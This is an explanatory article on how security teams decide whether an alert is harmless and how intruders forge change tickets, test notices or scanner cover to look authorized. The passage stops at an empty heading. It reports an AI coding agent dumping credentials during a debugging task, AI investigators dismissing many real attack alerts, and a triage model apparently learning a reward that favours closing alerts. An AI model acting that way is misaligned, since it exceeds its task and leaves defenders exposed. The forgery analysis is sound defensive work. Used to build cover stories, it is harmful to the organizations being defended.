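# Intrusions disguised as penetration tests or routine administration

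## How security teams decide that an alert is harmless

In an intrusion disguised as a penetration test or routine administration, the intruder leaves evidence that somebody approved the activity. A penetration test is an attack that an organization commissions against itself to find its weaknesses, and routine administration is the daily work of the staff who run its computers. Both involve things that intruders also do, such as logging in to servers, creating accounts, copying data and collecting passwords. An intruder can therefore create a cover story, for instance by planting a change ticket (a record that requests, approves and schedules work on a system) or by using the same remote-control software as the IT department.

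An intruder's cover story has to convince the security operations center (SOC), the team that receives an organization's security alerts and decides which need a response. Human analysts do this work, increasingly alongside model investigators, which are language models that read alerts and logs, sometimes query other systems, and give a verdict. Nearly everything they look at is harmless. Red Canary, a company that monitors other organizations' systems, reported in its *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) that its software generated 419 million leads across 1,700 organizations in 2025 and narrowed them to 8.5 million potentially malicious events. The company confirmed 110,000 threats, about one for every 77 of those events. An investigator who expects a harmless explanation is usually right, and a cover story relies on that expectation.

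### One alert, from detection to verdict

Suppose that at two in the morning a program on a company's file server reads the part of memory where Windows holds the credentials of logged-in users. Attackers do this to get into other machines, so a detection rule sends an alert to the security operations center (SOC). An analyst first triages the alert, which means deciding whether to close it, investigate further, or escalate it to someone more senior.

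Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe how analysts handled alerts in a university security operations center, where cybersecurity researchers worked as entry-level analysts. The tier-1 analysts, who were students, claimed an alert from the queue, read its details (addresses, times, type of event), looked for more information and wrote down their findings. Then they either closed the alert as a false positive or passed it to tier 2, whose analysts had more access to internal systems and knew the network better. Eight tickets that the researchers worked by hand took between 9 and 18 minutes each. Analysts often made the final decision using rules of thumb and tacit knowledge gained through experience.

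Analysts spend much of their effort gathering context. For the file server, the asset inventory shows the machine's purpose and owner, and identity records show whose account ran the program and whether that person administers servers. The analyst may then search for a change ticket covering that server at that hour, look at the schedule of security tests, and check how colleagues closed earlier alerts of the same kind. These records are seldom linked automatically. In one ticket, the language-model agent that Banstola and colleagues built had to find the internal network address behind an external one, then the device that held the address at the time, then the device's owner. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network to test detection systems and gave some detection rules an on-call schedule, a device inventory and a build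 registry (a record of where each piece of software came from).

An investigation by a language model follows much the same path. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, divided the work among separate model calls. In the first, the model receives the alert and an overview of the network logs and selects which queries to run. In another, it summarizes the results. In the last, it uses only that summary to classify the alert as malicious, benign, uncertain or "requires further investigation", in which case the loop runs once more. Facts omitted from the summary therefore cannot affect the verdict. This workflow searched only logs and had no access to a ticket system or test schedule. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built could also query the asset inventory and the address records, and a human analyst reviewed its report.

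In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed alerts handled by Intezer, a company that sells automated triage. One alert was for credential dumping. Its chain of processes began with Cursor, an AI code editor, which started a command shell. The shell then launched a Windows utility that copied process memory. Fishbein thinks the editor's agent was probably trying to finish a debugging task, but still created a serious risk to credentials. The chain of processes showed which program had acted, but not on whose behalf, and Fishbein warns that investigators of such alerts must also ask whether an attacker was exploiting the agent.

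### Detector errors and benign triggers

Alerts can be harmless for two reasons. In a detector error, the alert is wrong about what happened because the rule's logic was faulty or its data were bad. In a benign trigger, the alert correctly reports suspicious behavior, but the behavior is legitimate. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that analysts can dismiss a benign trigger only after checking local context.

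SOC software distinguishes correct alerts about expected activity from incorrect alerts. Analysts closing an incident in Microsoft Sentinel must choose a reason, and the options include "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" and "False Positive, incorrect alert logic". *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses similar labels for a triage system made of several language-model agents. It separates detector errors caused by flawed rules from those caused by bad data, and adds an "undetermined" class for alerts with too little evidence either way.

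The evidence needed to close an alert depends on whether the detector made an error or correctly reported real activity. An analyst can identify a detector error by comparing the rule with the raw log. If a program really did read credentials on a file server, the log isn't enough, because the entry could be identical whether a hired tester or a thief ran the program. The analyst needs to know whether the activity was permitted, and organizations keep that information elsewhere, in a ticket, a contract, a calendar or a manager's memory.

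The usual explanations for a harmless alert are an authorized test, a planned change, ordinary administration and approved software. An answer on Microsoft's support forum gives three examples of a benign positive: a penetration test, known activity by an approved application, and an administrator who raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change. Microsoft's guide to false positives adds service accounts whose normal work looks suspicious and deliberate security scanning from known addresses. The guide classes these as "false positives", so the terms are used more loosely in practice than the menu for closing alerts suggests. Each explanation normally has a corresponding artifact.

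| Explanation | How it would account for the file-server alert | Artifact that normally supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized test | Hired testers are collecting credentials, as an attacker would | Test schedule or notice with dates, systems and source addresses; word from the test's contact person |
| Planned change | Engineers are migrating the server, and their tool touches stored credentials | Approved change ticket; a maintenance window, the period set aside for planned work |
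| Ordinary administration | An administrator is diagnosing a login fault | A known administrator's account; an on-call entry; the usual remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, with which IT staff control computers from a distance |
| Approved software | A security product inspects memory as part of its job | Entry in the software inventory; valid code signature; earlier alerts on the same program that analysts closed |

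In Fishbein's data, the installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application set off a ransomware rule at several customers, and its code signature showed that the file was genuine. A valid signature is good evidence of who made a program, but much weaker evidence of who started it or why. Investigators should weigh each artifact by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the artifact is if the activity is legitimate than if it is an intrusion.

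### Why a wrong closure does more harm

If the analyst escalates the file-server alert and the program belonged to a tester, a colleague loses some time investigating before finding the mistake. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. The figures come from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI triage.

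If the analyst closes the alert and the program belonged to an intruder, no one is scheduled to review it again, and the intruder keeps the credentials. The next analyst who searches for similar alerts will also find that a colleague judged this one harmless. SOCs write exceptions to silence a rule where it keeps firing on ordinary activity, a practice that Canale reproduced in the simulation. A wrongly closed alert can contribute to such an exception.

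An attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one does not necessarily hide the whole intrusion. Canale therefore counts closed attack alerts separately from erased attacks, which the detectors caught but no analyst will see because triage left no alerts open. Broad explanations are more dangerous than narrow ones because a misread log entry may lead to one wrongly closed alert, while a ticket that appears to cover a server for a whole night can seem to explain everything the intruder does there.

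Escalating every alert isn't a solution, because analysts are already short of time. The organizations in Kohgadai's survey leave about 28% of their alerts uninvestigated on average. Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it threatened customer data, uptime or the business. The survey comes from a company that sells automated triage, but the risk of leaving alerts unread is still a fair argument for using it.

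Wrongly closing an alert can do much more harm than wrongly escalating one, so an investigator ought to look harder before closing. Tsegai and colleagues found that AI investigators did not. They replayed four days of recorded company logs through a working alert system and gave the resulting 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, to five AI investigators, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some answered after a few searches, while others ran several investigations or reviewed their own conclusions. Each of the five dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The AI investigators ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before dismissing. Four of the five also dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which no search returned anything, although an empty result shows only that one particular search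 found nothing.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would handle stolen credentials. The comparison between set-ups is more informative. Tsegai and colleagues also built one in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict and stronger evidence is required to dismiss an alert. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Much of the difference in missed attacks evidently came from how the investigation was organized. The model dismissed real attacks even though none of the attack alerts was reported to include a cover story.

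### How far closure is already automatic

Microsoft sells a triage agent that resolves an alert by itself when it classifies the alert as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies the activity as malicious. Microsoft's documentation from May 2026 lists the agent as generally available for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for selected cloud and identity alerts. Email is the easy case because, according to Microsoft, more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organizations. The preview alerts are more relevant to disguised intrusions. They include alerts for a possible credential access tool and for a penetration testing tool in a cluster running Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many machines. An intruder could explain away either alert by claiming to be doing authorized testing.

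Of roughly 16.9 million alerts that Fishbein reviewed, about 73,000 (0.43%) came from the use of AI tools. Intezer's platform closed 81.7% of these automatically, without an analyst seeing them, escalated 5.4%, and flagged the rest for follow-up. Only 79.8% had received a benign verdict, so at least 1.9% were closed without one. Another Intezer report covers the wider alert stream, with more than 25 million alerts that *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) describes as coming from live enterprise environments. According to an article in The Hacker News (2026) on that report, under 2% of alerts were escalated to a human and 98% of verdicts were accurate. The alerts that were not escalated may include some flagged for later attention, so the share closed unseen could be lower than 98%. Still, a 2% error rate on 25 million alerts would be half a million wrong verdicts, and an overall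 accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

Other vendors count different things. Stellar Cyber reports that, of 138,475 alerts from 124 days of customer trials, its software closed 64% as confident false positives, escalated 15% and labeled the rest informational (Help Net Security, *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, 2026). SentinelOne reports more than 8,500 investigations of critical alerts a day and lets customers decide where its software may act without human approval (Help Net Security, *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, 2026).

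Surveys of security teams show more caution. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents run AI in the SOC. Of these, 57% require a person to review every verdict before an alert is closed, and none gives the software full autonomy. That would leave about two in five of the AI-using teams, some forty respondents, where at least some alerts can close without review.

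A reviewer helps only if they would notice the deception. Stellar Cyber's headline figure, 99.7%, measures how often its software and human analysts reached the same verdict. If a forged change ticket had persuaded both, the alert would have counted as a success. Agreement rates therefore don't measure how useful either is against an intruder who plants evidence. That depends on which artifacts in the table they treat as strong proof of legitimacy, and whether those artifacts deserve that trust.

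## When evidence of authorization is worth believing

Suppose the analyst investigating the file-server alert finds a change ticket that covers the server at two in the morning. Authorized engineers would normally have such a ticket. But one might also exist during an intrusion, because the intruder forged it or struck on a night when engineers had planned real work there. How much the analyst should trust the ticket depends on how often authorized work has one compared with how often an intrusion does.

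### Diagnostic evidence and the likelihood ratio

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. Heuer (1999) taught this idea to analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a high temperature, which helps a doctor see that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness, because so many illnesses cause a fever.

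Heuer observed that most analysts start with the explanation they find most likely and check whether the evidence fits it. A ticket fits authorized work very well, so it passes that check whether or not it is genuine. In Heuer's method, the analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and estimates how probable it would be under each explanation. For a ticket, this means estimating how often authorized work has one and how often an attack has one. The first figure divided by the second is the ticket's likelihood ratio.

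A ratio of 1 means that tickets are equally common in both cases, so finding one should not change the analyst's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then takes a simple form:

odds of authorized work after seeing the ticket = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 9 to 1 mean nine authorized jobs for every attack, or a 10% chance of attack.

People often neglect the starting odds, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 99, but they started at 1 to 9,999, so the patient's chance of being ill is only about 1%. Axelsson then imagined a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions.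 Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false.

Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring a detector that is so often wrong. He cited much older security lore that an attacker should tackle an ordinary electronic alarm during the building's normal operations, because staff used to false alarms will be lax if it goes off. An intruder has similar cover during a maintenance window.

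### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 alerts, 900 come from authorized work and 100 from attacks, so before the analyst looks for a ticket, each alert has a 10% chance of being from an attack. A matching ticket exists for 80% of the authorized work. One also exists for 2% of the attacks, because some intruders happen to strike during real planned work.

| Share of attacks with a ticket | Authorized alerts with a ticket | Attack alerts with a ticket | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, ticket found | Chance of attack, no ticket |
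|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no forging) | 720 | 2 | 40 | 0.3% | 35% |
| 26.5% (a quarter of the other attackers forge one) | 720 | 26.5 | 3 | 3.5% | 29% |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Without forgery, a ticket is strong evidence, raising the odds of authorized work from 9 to 1 to 360 to 1. If a quarter of the 98 in every 100 attackers who lack a ticket forge one, a ticket still favors authorized work, but the chance of attack is nearly thirteen times what it would be without forgery. Once 80% of attacks have a ticket, finding one leaves the chance of attack at 10%, the same as before the ticket was found.

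A missing ticket is evidence too. Heuer advised analysts to ask what they should see if an explanation were true, and to notice when it is missing. When no intruders forge tickets, 180 authorized jobs and 98 attacks have no ticket, so a missing ticket raises the chance of attack to about 35%. Most alerts without a ticket are still harmless, so analysts get used to excusing missing tickets. Forgery weakens this warning as well, because intruders who forge tickets no longer trigger it.

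### When the chance of attack is low enough to close

Let R be the cost of a review, M the cost of a missed attack and p the chance of attack. A review costs R whatever it finds. Closing the alert costs nothing if the work was authorized and M if it was an attack, so on average it costs p × M. The analyst should therefore close only if p × M is less than R, or in other words if

p < R ÷ M

If missing an attack is as bad as doing 100 reviews, closing an alert without review is justified only when its chance of being an attack is below 1%. Without forgery, closing all 722 alerts that have tickets saves 722 reviews and misses two attacks, which is as bad as doing 200 reviews, so a ticket justifies closure. If a quarter of the ticketless attackers forge tickets, closing all the alerts with tickets saves about 747 reviews but misses 26 or 27 attacks, which is as bad as doing about 2,650 reviews,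 so a ticket no longer justifies closure. The chance of attack passes 1% once just over 5% of the ticketless attackers forge tickets.

The rule assumes that a review always finds the attack. If reviewers catch only half of the attacks, a review is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 2%. A SOC in that position would do better to improve its reviews than to close more alerts. The harm from a missed attack also varies by machine, and it is high for a server that holds administrators' credentials.

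Applying the threshold also requires a realistic base rate. At Red Canary's rate of one threat in 77 events, the chance of attack is 1.3% before anyone looks for a ticket. Even the doubtful ticket, with its ratio of 3, would lower that to 0.4%, and the rule would allow closure, but most of the reassurance would come from the base rate. Alerts for stolen credentials on a server at night may well be riskier than average, so a SOC should estimate the rate for that kind of alert if it has enough cases.

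Anyone who builds an automated investigator also sets a threshold, sometimes without meaning to. Tsegai and colleagues tell the model that gives their system's verdict that the cost of a missed attack "substantially exceeds" that of escalating a harmless event, but they give no figure. They let the model close an investigation if the evidence affirmatively explains the activity as benign. This requirement is sensible when nobody is planting evidence, but a convincing cover story would meet it.

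Canale did use numbers in the reward for training a small triage model. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for sending it to review. For an attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and earned half a point for sending it to review. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. By the rule above, this reward makes a missed attack only two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary review. A model that maximized this reward would close every alert in the worked example, including those with no ticket. Canale suspects that the trained model learned this incentive, but could not test that directly.

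### Two artifacts from one account

An analyst who finds two supporting artifacts can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the artifacts are independent. This means that among cases of authorized work, and separately among attacks, finding one artifact does not make the other more likely. Artifacts that an intruder writes through the same compromised account are not independent.

In the worked example, a message in the team's chat also announces the work. Such a message accompanies 80% of authorized jobs, with or without a ticket. Attackers who have a ticket post a message 80% of the time, using the account that opened the ticket, and other attackers never do. About 21 of the 100 attacks then have a message, so the message's likelihood ratio on its own is almost 4. If the analyst multiplies that by the ticket's ratio of 3, the chance of attack comes out just below 1%, and the analyst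 closes the alert.

Counting the alerts instead gives a 3.5% chance of attack, since both artifacts are present for 576 authorized jobs and about 21 attacks. That is the same chance as with the ticket alone, because the message was equally common among attackers and engineers who had tickets. The analyst should have calculated the second ratio only among alerts that already had a ticket.

Dependence between artifacts is easy to miss when they sit in different systems. If software creates a calendar entry from each ticket, the entry is just a copy of the ticket. If an engineer confirms the work after reading the ticket, the confirmation supports the ticket only as far as the engineer knew about the work independently of it.

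Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, describe the C-Scale, which rates the strength of digital evidence. Evidence ranks higher when several independent sources agree, particularly if they are hard to tamper with. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) gives a formal version of this idea for attestation, in which a computer reports measurements of its own state to an outside appraiser. To hide an incriminating measurement, an intruder has to alter every copy that reaches the appraiser, so each path to the appraiser must include a point where the intruder can tamper. A ticket and a chat message from the same account share such a point, because an intruder who controls the account can produce both.

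### Who can write the record

A record is attacker-writable if an intruder can set or change its content. Canale lists several fields in alerts that an intruder can set through normal use, including the path of the intruder's own program, its command line, the justification typed for an action, and the User-Agent, a label that software sends to a web server to identify itself. An intruder doesn't have to tamper with the log to put a false explanation there, because the log can accurately record a false statement that the intruder typed.

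Records that an intruder alters afterwards are a separate problem. Vanini and colleagues propose seven factors for judging how well a source resists tampering:

- whether the user can see it
- whether the user has permission to change it
- whether the machine has software that can edit it
- whether there are traces of someone accessing it
- encryption
- file format
- how the source is organized

Vanini and colleagues designed their simple scoring for ordinary investigations and warn that cases involving advanced attackers need finer scoring. Permissions matter most for a claim of authorization, and they can change during an attack. The researchers would treat previously protected files as accessible if there are signs that someone gained higher privileges. In the file-server alert, a real attacker may already hold the credentials of everyone logged in to the machine, including people who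 can open or approve tickets.

Evidence for a benign explanation varies widely in who can write it and what it takes to forge. The entries below describe typical arrangements, which may be weaker at a particular organization.

| Artifact | Who can write it | What a forger needs | Does it predate the alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program name, command line or typed justification | Whoever runs the program | Nothing beyond the access already gained | No, it is part of the activity |
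| Ticket that needs no second approver | Any account that can open tickets | One such account | Only if someone opened it beforehand |
| Ticket with a second approver | The requester and the approver | Two accounts, a careless approver or control of the ticket system | Usually, except for emergency work |
| Test notice held by the test's contact person | The client and the testing firm | Access to their records, or a deceived contact | Yes, for a scheduled test |
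| Valid code signature | The holder of the signing key | The key, or simply a copy of genuine signed software | Yes, but it doesn't show who ran the program this time |
| Earlier closures of similar alerts | SOC analysts | Earlier activity that analysts accepted as harmless | Yes, though an intruder may have caused them |

Heuer suggested noting beside each item of evidence how easily someone could fake it and who would have a reason to. In a likelihood ratio, the risk of forgery belongs in the denominator, the share of attacks that have the artifact. An artifact that is easy to forge can still be diagnostic if few intruders forge it. A SOC can measure how much of its authorized work has tickets, but it can't count the forged tickets it never detected. Heuer warned against dismissing deception just because no sign of it has turned up, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. A SOC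 that has never found a forged ticket should still allow for some in its estimate.

A record of authorization created before the alert is usually more credible than one created after it, because a forger would have had to know in advance which machine to use and when. But an intruder who has been inside for weeks can open a ticket well before the alert, so whether the record predates the intruder's first access matters more. A ticket opened after the work began isn't proof of an attack, since engineers sometimes do emergency work first and record it later.

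This assumes that the date is genuine. Vanini and colleagues describe how examiners looked for backdating in a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart. They recovered old copies of a database, compared them with later versions, and checked the dates inside the database against those in the file system. Forging a date without leaving inconsistencies among these records is difficult, but someone has to look for them. *Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) reports that Neale had earlier identified 27 published techniques for recognizing tampering, none of which had a public implementation that practitioners could use. Few SOCs are therefore likely to have a tool that would flag a backdated ticket.

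### When intruders can imitate authorized workers

The worked example assumed that a fixed share of intruders forge tickets. In practice intruders choose whether to forge, and they have more reason to do so when investigators close alerts because of a ticket. Game theorists model this as a signaling game, in which a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message about it, and the receiver then acts. Here the sender is the person whose activity triggered the alert, who is either authorized or an attacker. The message is the claim of authorization, and the receiver is the investigator.

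*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the game. The detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the message is false than when it is true. It can be a technology or the tendency of deceivers to give themselves away. The sign of a forged ticket might be a date that doesn't match other records, or activity that goes beyond the work described.

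The receiver revises the odds twice, first for the message and then for the detector's result. If attackers claim authorization as often as authorized workers do, which game theorists call pooling, the message has a likelihood ratio of 1. The receiver should then disregard it and rely only on the base rate and the detector. Heuer used similar reasoning in an invented exercise about whether Iraq would retaliate for a US bombing in 1993. He gave no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements because Saddam might not do what he said.

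Pawlick and colleagues' main numerical example uses a detector that catches 90% of false messages and wrongly flags 30% of true ones. Suppose everyone in the worked example claims authorization and this detector checks the claims. If it raises an alarm, the chance of attack rises from 10% to 25%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 1.6%, which is still above the 1% threshold, so the investigator should review the alert either way. To justify closing alerts when the detector raises no alarm, it would have to catch about 94% of false claims without wrongly flagging more true ones.

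Whether the detector should affect the decision depends on the base rate. Pawlick and colleagues found that when one type of sender is common enough, a receiver should ignore both the message and the detector and act on the base rate alone. When neither type is that common, the receiver should generally believe the message unless the detector raises an alarm. With the 1-to-100 cost ratio and everyone claiming authorization, the same detector would affect the decision only if between about 0.3% and 6.6% of such alerts were attacks. The investigator could close all of these alerts below that range and none above it.

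The rest of their model fits a SOC less well. They applied it to honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. There the defender is the sender and always wants the attacker to guess wrong, whereas an authorized engineer wants the investigator to guess right. They proved that tuning detectors to catch more lies, which also produces more false alarms, makes senders more honest. Because the senders' aims differ, that result doesn't carry over directly to a SOC, but the method of revising beliefs does. An engineer and an intruder both want the alert closed, and if an intruder can claim authorization without effort or risk, they have little reason not to.

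The model also takes the detector's accuracy as given. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), which restates the model, specifies that neither side can control the chance of an alarm. In a SOC both sides can, because a careful intruder leaves fewer inconsistencies and an investigator finds more of them by checking the claim against records that the intruder couldn't reach.

Forging evidence of authorization usually takes some effort, and the more it takes, the more alerts a SOC can safely close on that evidence alone. Suppose analysts review a random share of the alerts with tickets, and a review always exposes an attack. If forging a ticket takes a tenth of the effort an intruder would be willing to spend to get an alert closed, forging is worthwhile until analysts review at least 90% of the alerts with tickets, and the ticket saves them very little work. If it takes nine tenths,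 perhaps because the intruder has to break into two separate systems, reviewing 10% is enough to make forging not worth the effort.

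## Intrusions presented as penetration tests

An intruder can pass off almost any action as part of a penetration test. A change ticket covers one job on certain machines, but clients expect hired testers to steal passwords, take over accounts and move from server to server, because they want to know whether an attacker could. Once an analyst believes that a test is under way, they can attribute every later alert to it.

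Eye Security's *Stories from the SOC* (2025) describes a penetration test that looked like an attack. The company monitors its customers' networks, and its analysts received alerts that someone was typing commands by hand on a customer's machines. The person was trying to copy the parts of the Windows registry that hold password data and was running CrackMapExec, which can try credentials on many machines at once. Isolating the machines could have interrupted legitimate work, so the analysts first telephoned the customer, who confirmed that a test was scheduled. If the customer had been unreachable or unable to confirm this, incident responders would have stepped in within minutes.

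### Why tests and attacks look alike

Clients pay penetration testers to act like attackers, because a test built on methods no criminal uses would be worth little. When criminals find a new way in, a good tester tries it too. Attackers also copy testers, including red teams, which are groups of authorized testers who imitate real attackers, often without the SOC's knowledge. In *How we handle Attack Simulations*, MalcomVetter describes a circle in which real attackers copy red teams, who believe they are copying real attackers. MalcomVetter used to work on red teams and later co-founded Wirespeed, a company that handles alerts for its customers. He thinks government-backed hackers now copy red teams too, since a spy gains a great deal if the SOC mistakes the intrusion for an ordinary test.

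A technique that both groups use therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, although they may use it somewhat differently. MalcomVetter finds that real attackers usually spread further through a network and make less noise than attack-simulation products, which automatically run through a list of known attacks. But he is comparing attackers with software, and a skilled red team also tries to keep quiet, while a hurried criminal may be very noisy.

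### Tests that the SOC doesn't know about

In a no-notice test, the client tells only a few people, to see how the SOC responds without warning. Analysts who knew the dates might watch more closely than usual, or dismiss everything they saw as part of the test. Normally an analyst could confirm a test by finding its notice, but there is none to find during a secret test or a real attack, so the lack of a notice barely helps to tell them apart. The analyst can ask someone who would know, through a deconfliction procedure if the organization has one. Otherwise the analyst has to guess from names, tools and source addresses.

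Secret tests can be much more common than the real intrusions they resemble, which makes it tempting to guess "test". For example, a company might commission two secret tests a year and suffer a similar real intrusion once every five years (both numbers are invented). Over five years it would see ten tests and one intrusion, so the chance that any one of them is a real intrusion would be about 9%. An analyst who always guessed "test" would be right ten times out of eleven but would miss the only attack. That 9% is also far above the 1% threshold in the earlier worked example. A cue would have to be about ten times as common in tests as in intrusions to lower it to 1%. A tool that testers use twice as often as intruders do would lower it only to about 5%.

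Escalating a secret test also doesn't waste the reviewer's time the way an ordinary false alarm does, because the client is paying to find out whether the SOC will escalate.

Analysts do have a social reason not to report activity that looks like a test, though. MalcomVetter recalls customers shouting at him for reporting activity that was "obviously a test", and others shouting at him for failing to mention activity that his SOC had assumed was a test. His company now groups suspected test activity into one case, tells the customer that it looks like a simulation, and investigates it as a real attack. In normal operation, the company would also isolate the affected machine. Eye Security telephoned first and did not isolate anything before the call. Calling first avoids disrupting a legitimate test, but could give a real intruder a few more minutes to act. Isolating first makes more sense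 where an intruder could do serious damage quickly and the machine can be offline for an hour without much harm.

Even a confirmed test doesn't explain every alert that arrives during it. A real intruder may be in the network at the same time, which MalcomVetter calls cohabitation. When his red team faced that possibility, it stopped work until someone had established which activity was the testers'. An analyst who learns that a test is under way should therefore ask the testers whether they caused this particular alert on this machine. If they say they didn't, the test doesn't explain the alert.

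### Names that suggest a test

Names are the weakest of the usual cues for whether activity is a penetration test. A computer reports its own name when it joins a network, so whoever controls the computer can choose one that suggests testing. An intruder with administrator rights can do the same for a new account.

An obvious label is also slightly odd in a secret test, because a red team that wants to go unnoticed has no reason to label its machines. It fits an open test better, but then the SOC should have a notice listing the testers' machines and accounts. The name is very weak evidence unless it matches one that the client recorded before the test, in a place the intruder could not read. The match is then good evidence, because the analyst is relying on the client's record.

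Testers who imitate phishing may register domains that resemble the client's own or those of a well-known brand, just as criminals do, so a look-alike domain is consistent with either a test or a real attack. A domain that a known testing firm has used publicly for years is better evidence of a test, provided the analyst checks the exact spelling, since an intruder can register a look-alike of the testing firm's domain too.

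### Known testing tools

Investigators outside the targeted organization often have little evidence beyond tools and domains. The security company HarfangLab faced this problem with a campaign that its report *Supposed Grasshopper* traces to domains the operators registered in 2023. One domain imitated Israel's Ministry of Economy and Industry, and others imitated the brewer Carlsberg and a publisher of advertising software. Victims of the ministry version opened a file that displayed a picture telling them they had not won a vacation, while a small custom program downloaded two free, publicly available tools. Donut loads other programs into memory, and Sliver gives an operator remote control of the computer. HarfangLab thought the operators were using the ministry's name to reach individuals or local companies and were probably not attacking the government itself.

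HarfangLab concluded, with medium confidence, that the campaigns *could be* part of legitimate penetration testing. That is a cautious claim, and HarfangLab gave three reasons for it:

- **The targets were in unrelated industries.** A testing firm's clients might well be, but so might the victims of a criminal who attacks whoever is vulnerable.
- **The final tools were well-known and open source.** Testers like them, and so do attackers who want to save money or avoid leaving anything distinctive.
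- **One link led to a prank.** On at least one occasion it redirected a scanning service to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", an old internet joke. HarfangLab noted that the redirect might also have been a way to hide the real page from visitors in the wrong location.

Each reason makes a test somewhat more likely, but none comes close to settling the matter. HarfangLab also found nothing in the infrastructure or tools that pointed to a legitimate testing company. That isn't strong evidence of a crime, because a red team working in secret might hide its identity. HarfangLab left open who was responsible, but criticized the operators, if they were testers, for leaving malicious files where the public could download them. The Hacker News (2024) added that a legitimate test would still raise the question of why the testers needed to impersonate Israeli government agencies.

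A SOC inside one of the targeted companies would have been much better placed than HarfangLab to tell whether the activity was a penetration test, because it could have asked its own management whether anyone had ordered one. The tools would then have mattered mainly for checking the activity against the testers' account of what they had run.

Automated systems can also recognize testing tools. MalcomVetter's company keeps signatures for most attack-simulation products and adds a note to the case when one matches. The investigation continues after a match because, he accepts, the match can be wrong and hide a real attacker. A rule that closed alerts on a match would give intruders a good reason to use the same product.

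### Approved scanner addresses

Many organizations run a vulnerability scanner, a program that probes their machines for known weaknesses. Its traffic looks like the early stage of an attack, so defenders often set their detection software to ignore the scanner's address. This prevents many false alarms, but it also means the software will ignore an intruder who takes control of the scanner and attacks from that address.

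Vectra AI's *Attackers Can Use Your Admin Tools to Spy, Spread, and Steal* (2018) describes a red team exercise at a manufacturing company. The defenders had set Vectra's network-monitoring product to treat scans from their Nessus scanner as approved. The red team took advantage of this by secretly gaining access to the scanner and beginning to look for targets from it.

The red team gave itself away when the scanner began probing, in an unfamiliar sequence, address ranges that the security team wouldn't normally scan, including some that had not previously existed on the network. Vectra's product at first gave the activity only a medium threat score because nothing yet indicated that an attacker had moved deeper into the network. Then the red team found servers with vulnerable databases and another server with weak administrator passwords, and began attacking them from the scanner. The product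 raised the score to critical, and the defenders isolated the red team before it could steal data.

The story is a vendor's advertisement, written in the voice of the product, about an unnamed customer. It gives no idea how often the product would flag a legitimate scan of a newly built part of the network, which would also reach unfamiliar addresses. Its underlying point is still sound, because a scanner's address is good evidence of which machine sent the traffic but doesn't identify the person using it. Guessing administrators' passwords also differs from routinely scanning for exposed machines, so an exemption for the scan shouldn't cover password guessing.

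The red team in this story had permission to attack the company, but the scanner's exemption was not meant to cover the team's activity. An analyst who closed the alerts as the work of the company's scanner would have been wrong, even though no criminal was involved. A real intruder on the same machine could have produced the same alerts.

Testing firms often tell a client in advance which external IP addresses they will use. An attacker can't easily maintain a two-way connection from someone else's address without controlling a machine or network there, so a match with the firm's list is fairly strong evidence that the traffic came through the firm's systems. The evidence is weaker if the address belongs to a cloud provider, which may have given it to another customer since the firm made the list. A match also doesn't show that the client agreed to that particular test on that day.

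### A named client or testing firm

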